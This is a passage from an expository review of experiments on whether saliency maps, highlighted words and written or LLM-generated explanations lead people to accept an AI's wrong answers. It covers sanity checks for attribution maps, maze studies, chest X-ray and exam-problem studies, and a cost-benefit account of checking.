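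The negative signals represent evidence against the class, and in the plain gradient they cancel some of the positive ones. Without the negative signals, the map mostly shows which pixels excited the active units. Many units in the early layers respond to edges, so the map looks like a line drawing of the photograph.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed this mathematically in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-Based Visualizations*. They concluded that guided backpropagation partially reconstructs the input image, a process that has little to do with the network's decision. They attributed the clear pictures to the extra condition in the backward pass and to the connection of each unit in a convolutional network to only a small area of the layer below. Both are present even when the network's weights are random, but the plain gradient of such a network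 looks like noise.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several attribution methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its predictions should change. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed until the randomisation reached the lowest layers. The researchers compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any trained model, and warned against judging attribution methods by eye.

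*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) later extended the criticism to methods that use modified rules to send signals back through a network, including versions of LRP. Except for DeepLIFT, the methods it examined produced maps that did not depend on the weights of the later layers.

Other researchers questioned the test. Yona and Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the test's results depend partly on the chosen task. If a photograph contains one prominent object, for example, maps from a trained and a randomised network might both highlight it. Some of the original conclusions did not hold on simple tasks they designed. Binder and colleagues pointed out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023) that meaningless, noisy maps can easily pass the test. They also showed that strongly activated units in the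 lower layers tend to keep influencing the output after the upper layers are randomised, so a good map shouldn't necessarily change completely.

These are good reasons not to rank attribution methods by this test alone, but they do little to defend guided backpropagation. Nie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way, and Selvaraju and colleagues had already observed that its maps look nearly the same whichever class the user asks about. Its good score on Deletion in Kares and colleagues' study isn't conclusive either, because blacking out the edges in a photograph would probably lower almost any network's confidence.

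There is little evidence from users on whether such maps persuade people. Müller describes a 2022 experiment in which people decided how strongly they would recommend an AI model after seeing its predictions and saliency maps. For a model with re-initialised weights, the maps did not lead to more realistic evaluations, and participants tended to ignore them and go by the labels. Going by the labels helps people who can see that a label is wrong, but it wouldn't help someone who can't tell one breed of dog from another.

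Even if guided backpropagation is unlikely to pass on a specific mistake, its maps could make any label shown beside them seem more credible. If so, acceptance should rise for both correct and wrong predictions.

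## Are highlighted text and written explanations copied too?

People also repeat a model's mistakes when they see highlighted words or read a written explanation. Prose is easier to interpret than a heatmap, so if ease of use leads to copying, people should copy more errors when the explanation is in prose. An experiment with doctors and medical students found some evidence of this, but the results for language models are mixed. Written explanations also differ from heatmaps in length, tone and one-sidedness, and any of these could make them more convincing.

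### Three highlighted words in a film review

Biessmann and Refiano cite an earlier experiment with text to support their claim that intuitive explanations lead people to replicate a model's predictions. In *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, Schmidt and Biessmann (2019) had crowd workers decide whether IMDb film reviews were positive or negative. In a second task, workers sorted books into nine categories based on their product descriptions.

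Workers saw either the plain text, the text with three words highlighted by LIME, or the text with three words highlighted by a simpler method called COVAR. LIME ranks words by their effect on the prediction for that one text, while COVAR scores each word by how closely it tracks the model's predictions across the whole collection. The model classified about 87% of film reviews correctly. Workers didn't see its predictions and didn't know a model was involved.

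Schmidt and Biessmann combined people's speed and their agreement with the model in an information transfer rate, measured in bits per second:

$$\text{ITR}_M = \frac{I(H, M)}{t}$$

Here $t$ is the average response time and $I(H, M)$ is the mutual information between people's answers $H$ and the model's predictions $M$, which measures how much one reveals about the other. It is 0 if they are unrelated, and 1 bit if two equally common answers always match. The trust score divides this rate by the same rate for the true labels $Y$:

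$$\bar{T} = \frac{\text{ITR}_M}{\text{ITR}_Y}$$

A score above 1 means that people's answers are more informative about the model's predictions than about the truth. Schmidt and Biessmann also wanted the score to reflect how long people take to decide, but both rates are divided by the same average time, so the time cancels out.

The trust score doesn't directly give the share of the model's errors that people repeated, but for the film reviews it is possible to estimate it. Multiplying the first rate by the response time gives the mutual information, which implies that people gave the model's answer about 74% of the time without highlights, 82% with LIME and 88% with COVAR. Agreeing with the model and being right are the same thing except when the model is wrong. If $G$ is agreement with the model, $A$ is people's accuracy, $q$ is the model's accuracy and $b$ is the share of its errors that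 people repeated, then

$$G - A = (1 - q)(2b - 1)$$

| Film reviews | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 78.0% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| Seconds per review | 8.9 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Trust score | 0.713 | 0.961 | 1.215 |
| Model's errors repeated (estimate) | 35% | 51% | 63% |

The estimates could be off by several points, because they treat positive and negative reviews alike and assume that the model was as accurate on these reviews as on its full test set. The rise is still large, though. This experiment also avoids the main problem with the one on masked faces, because workers had to choose an answer and couldn't say "I don't know". The same calculation suggests that COVAR raised people's accuracy from about 80% to 92% on reviews the model got right and lowered it on those the model got wrong, as we would expect if highlights pass on the model's mistakes.

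With two equally common answers, a score of 1 means people repeated about half of the model's errors. They can therefore copy many more errors with highlights than without and still score below 1, as they seem to have done with LIME. Schmidt and Biessmann, however, took scores below 1, including those with LIME, as a sign that people did not tend to replicate the model's mistakes.

Copying was most common with the method that people used fastest and most accurately, so this experiment supports the stronger claim. It doesn't isolate the effect of ease, though, because LIME and COVAR could highlight different words. COVAR favours words that go with praise or complaint across all reviews, which may be the words most likely to mislead a hurried reader. For example, if a hostile review calls a film's scenery "beautiful", highlighting that word makes the review look kinder than it is. Workers were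 certainly hurried, since the reviews were 400 to 1,000 characters long and few people can read that much carefully in seven seconds.

The book task doesn't show the same pattern. COVAR raised accuracy from 61.7% to 65.9% and cut the average time from 8.7 to 8.1 seconds, but the trust score barely changed, from 0.946 to 0.959. Perhaps the gain in ease was too small to matter, or three words are less informative about a book's category than about a reviewer's opinion. Schmidt and Biessmann report no significance test for the trust score in either task, so the film result needs replication.

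### Highlights for a language model's answers

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, showed people a language model's answer together with the highlights. The model, BERT, answers a question by picking out words from a passage. In one example, the question was what title Genghis Khan received after his death. BERT's answer was "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", and the map highlighted "posthumously declared" in the passage. The highlighted words match the question, but the correct answer is "Khagan", which appears in the same sentence.

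The researchers first had 40 people answer questions and explain their answers by highlighting text in the passage or by writing an explanation. They then had 136 other people judge eight answers each, four right and four wrong. Everyone could read the full passage. The researchers told them that all the answers and explanations came from an AI, even when people had written them.

Participants accepted 261 of the 544 wrong answers, an overreliance of 48%, but rejected only 29 of the 544 correct ones. The paper's breakdown by display combines both kinds of mistake, so the last column below gives the highest possible overreliance, assuming that every mistake was an accepted wrong answer. The true figures are probably not much lower, because nine in ten mistakes across the whole study were accepted wrong answers.

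| Display | Correct judgements | Highest possible overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 79.2% | 42% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.8% | 38% |
| Conservative LRP, a version of LRP for language models | 72.5% | 55% |
| Human highlights | 71.9% | 56% |
| Only the answer highlighted | 71.7% | 57% |

Participants rated human highlights 1.2 points more helpful than integrated gradients on a five-point scale. They also needed less time with the human highlights, but made more mistakes. Pafla and colleagues suggest that the less helpful maps made people check the passage more thoroughly. This would fit the stronger claim, but the differences in accuracy were not significant, and there were only 15 or 16 people per display. The two groups also didn't always judge the same errors, because the human highlights supported wrong answers that people had given, while the machine maps supported BERT's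 wrong answers.

People who trusted the AI more tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.38), as did those who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26). Pafla and colleagues see this as a sign of overreliance. However, the study's design partly explains these correlations. Half the answers were wrong, so anyone inclined to accept answers would score badly, whatever the explanation.

The researchers also suspect "explanation confirmation bias", meaning that people judge a map by whether it highlights what they would have highlighted themselves. Participants rated human highlights as higher in quality than integrated gradients only when the answer was correct. The researchers say they had the same reaction when they tried the maps before the study.

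This is one reason they advise designers, "Do not call saliency maps explanations". The other is that people did no better with the maps than without them. The researchers recommend presenting maps as a way to explore a long text. That seems sensible, because people expect an explanation to give a reason, and a map only marks parts of the text. But the researchers didn't test whether a different name would change how often people accept wrong answers.

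The study also tested written explanations, using a separate set of questions. People were right 67.5% of the time with explanations by ChatGPT, 76.7% with explanations by other people and 72.5% with no explanation. These differences were not significant either. Because the questions differed, the results can't show whether people copy more errors from prose than from highlights.

### Written explanations of chest X-rays

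*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) directly compared written explanations with saliency maps. The 85 participants were medical students and doctors who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays. For every X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The AI was right 70% of the time.

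The AI's suggestion appeared alone, with a Grad-CAM map, with a written explanation, or with both. The written explanations came from a model trained on real radiology reports, so they described a finding's location and size and how certain the finding was, much as a radiologist would. The same image classifier made all the suggestions, but the researchers told participants that each of the four displays came from a different AI.

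When the AI was wrong, participants accepted its suggestion 6.2 percentage points more often with a written explanation than with a saliency map, and 7.3 points more often than with the two together. When the AI was right but its explanation was relatively inaccurate, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with a written explanation than with a map, again because they agreed with the AI more often. Across all X-rays, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with a written explanation and 63.8% on average with the other displays. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

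Three expert radiologists had rated the accuracy of each explanation from 1 to 7. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they rated how well the explanation identified signs relevant to that suggestion. An explanation could therefore be rated accurate even when the suggestion was wrong. For example, a text might correctly describe a hazy area in the lower lung that could be a sign of pneumonia, when the patient actually has something else. A doctor who checks will find the hazy area where the text describes it, and may take this as confirmation of pneumonia.

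These accurate explanations did mislead people. Participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when it came with a relatively accurate written explanation than when it came with none. Saliency maps could mislead too. Participants were 4.9 points less accurate than without an explanation when a map's accuracy didn't match the AI's, meaning that an accurate map accompanied a wrong suggestion or an inaccurate map accompanied a correct one. More accurate explanations would therefore not solve the problem on their own, since a doctor can verify everything in an explanation and still accept a wrong diagnosis.

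Participants rated the written explanations above the maps on all five qualities in a survey, including how easy they were to understand. They also thought the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate. But they took longer with written explanations, averaging 42.8 seconds per X-ray compared with 39.6 for maps and 36.0 for no explanation. The written explanations may therefore have persuaded them for some reason other than ease of use.

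The results for the display with both kinds of explanation also count against a simple link between ease of reading and copying. This display included the same sort of prose and took about as long, at 43.1 seconds, but people accepted fewer wrong suggestions with it. Perhaps the map gave them something to check the text against. When the explanation's accuracy matched the AI's, participants were 6.3 points more accurate with both kinds of explanation than with none.

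The evidence for overreliance on written explanations is weaker than the main differences suggest. Kayser and colleagues made many comparisons, and some effects were no longer significant after they corrected for this. The one effect they name as still significant is the benefit of combining both kinds of explanation when the explanations' accuracy matched the AI's.

### Reasons written by language models

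Current language models can produce pages of reasoning for any answer, right or wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how people react to such reasoning on problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They recruited high school graduates, who could follow an argument about physics or chemistry but usually couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

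Five groups of 25 people each saw a different display. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. A fourth group read an argument for the answer, which a second model wrote afterwards, and a fifth read arguments for and against. The table adds sensitivity $d'$ and response bias $c$, calculated from the two acceptance rates.

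| Display | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. The figures only partly support this. People who saw the traces accepted just as many wrong answers as those who saw only the answer, but more correct ones, so if anything they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument had higher overreliance than the answer alone, by 4 points. Each rate for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements, so a difference between two groups has a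 margin of error of about 14 points, and none of the differences in overreliance is clearly more than chance.

The paper's main measure, "false trust", is also different from overreliance because it is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation. This contradicts the paper's claim that traces and one-sided arguments raised false trust above the baseline.

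The clearest pattern is that participants accepted wrong answers more often when they found the traces helpful. After each problem, they said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The paper's figures imply that they accepted 43 of the 51 wrong answers whose traces they found helpful (84%) and 11 of the 49 whose traces they didn't (22%). Understanding the trace may have convinced them, but they may also have found it helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right, as people probably do.

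Palod and colleagues also summarise a 2025 experiment by Kim, Vaughan and others, in which explanations from language models made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. The experiment used general knowledge questions, which people may have known more about than the exam problems.

### Separating ease from persuasion, length and confidence

None of these experiments varied only how easy the prose was to read, for example by putting the same arguments into plainer words without changing their length or tone. But some provide evidence about the other qualities.

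In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models were very effective at convincing people of answers to scientific reasoning questions, even when those answers were false. The paper suggests that people may have had little confidence in their own answers, or that the questions suited the models' information-dense style of argument. Dense prose is usually harder to read, so if density helped, ease of reading was not what persuaded people. When participants could see how reliable an AI had been on earlier questions, they relied more on a helpful AI than an unhelpful one.

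Seeing arguments for both sides also seems to make people follow the model less. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people discussed questions with a language model and gave the probability that its guess was right, before and after. On average, the discussion multiplied the odds they gave by about 2.9 if they had seen arguments for both possible answers, compared with about 5 if they hadn't. That average includes correct guesses, so the arguments may have made people more cautious in general without making them better at spotting errors. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, overreliance was also 11 points lower with arguments for and against than with a one-sided argument, although that difference could be due to chance.

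There is less evidence about length. In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted slightly fewer wrong answers with summaries than with full traces of the same kind of reasoning (51% compared with 54%). This doesn't suggest that shorter text misleads people more, but the summaries and raw traces differed in polish as well as length. In Pafla and colleagues' study, people trusted ChatGPT's explanations less than sentences taken from the passage, possibly because ChatGPT's were wordier, but they made exactly as many mistakes with either.

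*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) most carefully isolated the effect of how confident an AI sounds. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture with a description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. The researchers planted errors in most of the reasoning and varied its tone by changing a few words, such as replacing "might" and "perhaps" with "definitely" and "clear". Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the AI.

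Participants reported an error 50.4% of the time when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. A confident tone therefore made people less likely to object to the reasoning, but their agreement with the verdict and trust in the AI hardly changed.

Those three rates average 46%, well below the 58% average for the three kinds of planted error, so they seem to include reasoning without errors. If so, a confident tone may have made people more reluctant to report errors, whether or not there were any, without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

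Whether people noticed an error depended more on the kind of error than on the explanation's tone. They noticed 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details, but only 39.4% of omissions, where the researchers had removed a necessary step. Like a saliency map that leaves contrary evidence unmarked, an explanation with a missing step gives readers no visible statement to object to. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common error in reasoning that six current models produced on their own. Removing a step can also make an explanation shorter and quicker to read, so some explanations may be easy to read because they leave out the step that would have revealed the mistake.

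## When an easy explanation helps people catch errors

An explanation can also be easy to read because it shows a mistake plainly. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), people solved mazes with an AI's help. On large mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers when they could see the AI's route, and fewest when the display made the mistake obvious. This is the main evidence against the simple claim that easy-to-read explanations lead people to copy an AI's mistakes. But a route through a maze is very different from a heatmap, so the result may not carry over to photographs.

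### Five experiments with mazes

Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was correct. The AI suggested an exit, and the person chose one. Someone who guessed at random would match a wrong suggestion 25% of the time, compared with 50% in a yes-or-no task, so matches were better evidence of overreliance.

The researchers prepared the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI. They made 80% of them correct, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Participants practised with feedback, then worked through the test mazes without it. Those given small (10 × 10 cells) or medium (25 × 25) mazes saw 30 test mazes, six of them with wrong suggestions. Those given large mazes (50 × 50) saw 15, three of them with wrong suggestions.

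The main explanation was a red path from the start to the suggested exit. The path followed the corridors if the suggestion was correct and went through a wall if it was wrong.

The five studies had 731 participants in all, because studies 2 and 3 reused some groups.

| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether people saw the red path | The path reduced overreliance only on large mazes |
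| 2 | 340 (170 new) | Red path or written directions | Overreliance was lower with the path on medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 286 (31 new) | Five displays, on large mazes | Overreliance was lowest when the path changed colour at the wall |
| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Maze size and type of explanation | People gave up more pay for the path on medium mazes than on small ones, and more for the path than for written directions |

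In study 1, people who saw only the suggestion accepted more wrong exits on medium mazes than on small ones. The red path made no clear difference on either size. The researchers had kept a small maze only if all six of their pre-testers solved it, so there was probably little overreliance on those mazes for the path to remove.

The path reduced overreliance on large mazes. The paper plots the overreliance rates and gives the differences as model estimates, which appear to be in log odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 5.7 times as high without the path as with it, with a 95% interval from about 2.4 to 16. For example, an overreliance rate of 50% without the path would correspond to about 15% with it. People were also more accurate overall with the path, which suggests that they were better at telling good suggestions from bad ones and not just more suspicious.

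Study 2 replaced the path with written directions beside the maze ("left, up, right, up"). To use them, people had to trace every step, which is about as much work as solving the maze. On both medium and large mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about five times as high with the directions as with the path. If the stronger claim about saliency maps were right, people would have copied more errors with the path, because it is easier to use.

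Overreliance was no higher with the written directions than with the AI's suggestion alone, so people don't seem to have trusted the AI more just because it gave an explanation. On medium mazes, overreliance was clearly lower with the red path than with the written directions, but not clearly lower than with no explanation.

The explanations in Study 3 were designed to make mistakes impossible to miss. Sixteen people saw the path stop at the wall it should not have crossed, and 15 others saw it continue beyond the wall in blue. Average overreliance with the blue path was 0%. However, the study was exploratory, and those 15 people saw only about 45 wrong suggestions in total. Even if the true rate were 5%, there would be about a one in ten chance of observing zero.

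The blue path also appeared only when the AI was wrong, and people had practised with feedback, so they could have learned that blue meant a mistake. A real system that could detect where to change the colour could also detect that its answer was wrong, and withhold it. The result shows, as Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded, that people reject an answer when they can see it is wrong, but it doesn't show that a real system could offer such a display.

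In study 4, each participant solved some large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high with the smaller bonus. The bonus didn't change the explanation, so some of the overreliance must have come from people not bothering to check. Participants in the first three studies received a flat $4 however well they did.

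Study 5 measured how much people valued an explanation. They repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. The pay for the option with an explanation fell when they chose it and rose when they refused it, until it settled near the point where they had no preference. People gave up about 17 more credits for the red path on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for the path than for written directions. However, 100 credits were worth only 5 or 10 cents. People may also pay for a display that saves them effort without using it to check anything, so this study provides weaker evidence about copying than the other four.

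Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier tried to show the same effect with text. People answered questions about one or five paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the explanation highlighted the model's answer in the passage. The researchers stopped these studies early because there did not appear to be a large effect. They suspected that even five paragraphs were too easy, because many participants wrote that they had skimmed for key words. That is reasonable, but the positive results still come only from mazes, which the researchers chose partly because they could control the difficulty.

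### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain their results with a cost-benefit account from behavioural economics. People can accept the AI's answer, which takes no effort, or they can solve the task alone or use the explanation to check the answer. They choose, perhaps unconsciously, by weighing the effort against the benefit of being right. On this view, overreliance is partly a strategy and not just a fixed bias.

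An invented example shows how this could work. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is wrong, $s$ the share of its errors that checking finds, $V$ the value of catching an error and $c$ the cost of checking. If checking never makes a person reject a correct answer, it pays when

$$p \times s \times V > c$$

Suppose the model is wrong 20% of the time and catching an error is worth 10 points. Checking an answer without help subtracts 3 points and catches 90% of errors. Checking therefore gains 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8 points on average, less than the 3 points it loses, so a sensible person accepts every answer. The table shows what happens when the explanation or the reward changes.

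| | Cost | Errors found | Average return | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3 | 90% | 1.8 | Accept |
| Explanation that exposes most errors | 1 | 90% | 1.8 | Check |
| Explanation that exposes few errors | 1 | 30% | 0.6 | Accept |
| No explanation, errors worth 20 points | 3 | 90% | 3.6 | Check |

The second row corresponds to the red path on a large maze, and the last row to the larger bonus. The third row may be closer to many saliency maps. Such a map takes as little effort to inspect as the path, but it reveals so few errors that inspecting it isn't worthwhile.

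The third row explains why a map might fail to reduce copying, but not why it would increase it, because people were already accepting everything. A map could increase copying if people overestimate how many errors it exposes. Suppose catching an error is worth 20 points, and people check the photograph unaided and miss only 10% of errors, for a net gain of 0.6 points per case. If inspecting a map subtracts 1 point and exposes 30% of errors, the net gain is only 0.2 points, so a well-informed person would ignore the map. But someone who believed that it exposed 90% would expect a net gain of 2.6 points, study the map instead of the photograph, and miss 70% of the errors. The maze experiments don't test this possibility, because their paths exposed every error.

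The example also shows that people have less reason to check a more accurate model. Even with the good explanation in the second row, checking is worthwhile only if the model is wrong more than about 11% of the time. Below that rate, people would accept all of the model's errors, an overreliance of 100%, and would still be making a sensible choice by this standard. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make a related objection to counting every accepted error as a failure. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, it makes sense for an unsure person to follow the AI, even when the AI turns out to be wrong. They prefer to judge reliance by who could be expected to do better, given what was known at the time.

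A weakness of the cost-benefit account is that it can explain almost any null result after the fact. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed in one earlier study because judging the sentiment of a text was already easy without them, and because the explanations for a set of logic problems were too hard to follow. Both may be true, but a proper test needs a separate measure of the effort of checking, such as how long people take to find an error when told to look for one. Varying the maze size and the explanation format comes closer to such a test than comparing unrelated tasks.

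### Why saliency maps rarely let people verify an answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They count an improvement only when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. This standard is demanding because a person who blindly follows a very accurate AI may do better than they would alone, but no better than the AI.

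They sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In five cases, including the mazes, it did, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 showed this gain, and in those three it also appeared when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. The 24 include both results for saliency maps, which come from the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues with dogs and everyday objects and the one by Kim and colleagues without class names.

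The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The evidence would be stronger if independent raters had made that decision after seeing only the tasks and explanations.

Fok and Weld's argument about why some explanations work doesn't depend on the table. Finding a way through a maze means searching many dead ends, but checking a proposed path only means following it once. Many mathematical puzzles are also hard to solve but easy to check. Fok and Weld point to similar findings about groups. When a group works on a maths problem, it's enough for one member to have the right answer, provided that person can demonstrate it to the others.

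Highlighting can work in this way too when the highlighted text contains the whole answer. For example, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia that names Ulm is enough to answer the question of where Albert Einstein was born. But a few highlighted phrases of praise in a film review are only part of the evidence about whether the review is positive, because it may go on to call the film terrible.

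A saliency map over a photograph is usually more like the film review. Fok and Weld give two reasons why explanations of this kind rarely expose errors reliably:

- The model can be wrong for a plausible reason. It may look at the dog's face, as a person would, and still name the wrong breed.
- The model can be right for a bad reason. A viewer who notices the odd highlight may then reject a correct answer. Even a viewer who avoids this mistake still has to work out the answer alone.

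A saliency map can occasionally reveal a serious flaw. If a model diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and the map highlights an artefact outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. But this only helps when the highlight falls somewhere obviously irrelevant. Ray and colleagues' heatmaps were about as sensible for wrong answers as for right ones, so such warnings may be rare.

A saliency map for one breed of dog also leaves out the evidence for other breeds. Another of Fok and Weld's examples illustrates why this is a problem. Suppose a maze has three exits and the question is which one is closest. A path to the AI's chosen exit proves that the exit is reachable, but not that the others are further away. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

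Whether people can use an explanation to check a model's answer also depends on what they know. Everyone understands that a path can't go through a wall, but someone who has never learned what distinguishes two dog breeds can't use a highlighted muzzle to tell them apart.

Some easy explanations give readers no way to check the AI's answer. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021), 300 people predicted either whether a defendant would reoffend within two years or whether someone had a high income. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a short rule listing the facts that were enough to produce it. A reader can confirm in seconds that these facts match the defendant's file, but neither the rule nor the file shows whether the defendant will reoffend.

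The rules made no clear difference. On the income task, people were more accurate with the AI's prediction than without it, but adding the rule did not significantly improve accuracy further. On the reoffending task, neither the predictions nor the rules significantly improved accuracy. People could tell to some extent when the AI was right, but the rules did not significantly change that either. With 50 people per display in each task, the study could have missed a small effect.

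Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether people can verify the answer. For example, the red paths in the mazes were not faithful to any model's reasoning, because no AI had computed them, but they still helped people catch mistakes.

### Highlighted words for easy and hard decisions

The explanation helped on hard maze tasks but not on easy ones. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found almost the reverse with highlighted text. Their 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. When the AI helped, 103 participants saw only its prediction, and 97 also saw LIME's highlights of the words that counted most for and against that prediction.

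The researchers focused on 14 biographies that the AI had misclassified. Each participant classified nine of these alone and the other five with the AI, mixed in with 14 biographies that it had classified correctly. To measure how hard a biography was, Zhang and colleagues looked at how much people disagreed about it when they worked alone:

$$D = 1 - \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}$$

Here $a$ is the share of people who gave the most common answer. With five professions to choose from, $a$ can't be lower than 0.2. The difficulty $D$ of a biography is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people split evenly among all five professions. If 84% give the same answer, $D$ is 0.2.

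The table shows how often a typical participant chose the AI's wrong answer, calculated from the coefficients of the paper's statistical models.

| Difficulty | Biographies | Working alone | AI's prediction | Prediction and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (below 0.25) | 3 | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium (0.25 to 0.5) | 8 | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard (above 0.5) | 3 | 51% | 74% | 77% |

The highlights reduced agreement with wrong predictions on easy biographies, and this benefit shrank as the decisions became harder. In a statistical model of all 14 biographies, this decline was significant (p = 0.039), and the benefit disappeared at a difficulty of about 0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people can use highlights to verify a prediction only when they already have a good idea of the answer.

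The slight increase on hard biographies is much less certain. When the researchers analysed the three levels separately, they found no significant difference between the two displays at any level in how much each raised agreement compared with working alone. The results for easy and hard biographies also come from only three texts each. The main statistical model accounted for differences between participants but not for other differences between biographies, so a different set of texts might not show the same pattern.

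On the hard biographies, people chose the AI's wrong answer about half the time even when they weren't shown it (first column of percentages). Zhang and colleagues had tried to avoid this by excluding biographies on which the most common answer among 12 volunteers matched the AI's, but the volunteers' answers didn't predict the main participants' answers well. Copying therefore accounts for less than half of the 77%, because many of those people would have given the same answer anyway.

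Some of the official labels are also doubtful. One hard biography describes a woman who was a professor of public policy at Harvard for ten years, but its label is "psychologist", so the study counted the AI's answer, "professor", as wrong. Accepting that answer was reasonable, so part of what looks like overreliance may be disagreement with the dataset, as with ImageNet's narrow labels.

The contrast with the mazes arises partly because "hard" means something different in each task. A large maze takes more effort, but anyone who follows the path can see whether it crosses a wall. A hard biography takes no more effort to read than an easy one, but it seems to fit more than one profession. The red path made it easier to check an answer that people were able to judge, but highlighted words can't do that for someone who doesn't know which profession fits.

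This doesn't explain why the highlights helped on easy biographies but the path made no difference on small mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account predicts little benefit when people can easily find the answer themselves, and Zhang and colleagues had also expected no effect on easy decisions. Perhaps people with the AI's prediction were reading carelessly, and an odd highlight made some of them look again. But that explanation came after the results and rests on three biographies.

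### Easy to accept or easy to check

Together, these studies suggest that an explanation can be "easy to use" in two ways. It can be easy to accept, meaning that people quickly understand it and find it reasonable. It can also make the answer easy to check, meaning that it would look different if the answer were wrong and the viewer could spot the difference with little effort. The red path was easy to use in both ways. A heatmap over a dog's face may only be easy to accept, because it can look just as reasonable when the breed is wrong.

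This distinction explains how easier explanations could reduce copying in mazes and increase it elsewhere. It also fits the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, in which doctors could confirm what the text described without confirming the diagnosis. The experiment with masked faces measured how readily people named an emotion, not how easily they could check an answer.

Given this distinction, the maze results don't refute the stronger claim about saliency maps. But the distinction doesn't show that explanations which are only easy to accept cause more copying, so the stronger claim still needs its own evidence. None of these experiments varied both qualities within the same task, for example by making a map easier to read without making errors easier to find.

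Mazes also suit explanations better than photographs do. A maze path is a complete argument for an exit, while a saliency map shows only which areas mattered. In the experiments, every wrong path crossed a wall and no correct path did, so anyone who checked the path for wall crossings could tell whether the answer was right. Saliency maps offer no such check, and Vasconcelos and colleagues leave open whether their account applies to the incomplete highlights used in image classification.

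It may be hard to build explanations for photographs that work as well as the maze path. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos said that developers have few ways to produce explanations that take much less work to verify than the task itself. She suggested designing explanations that "make errors of AI easy to spot".

Whether a display helps people catch errors can depend on the viewer and the image. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, for example, the similar photographs may have helped people catch some errors on everyday objects. The dog photographs were just as easy to look at, but most people could not tell from them that the label was wrong.

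## What happens when doctors use the maps

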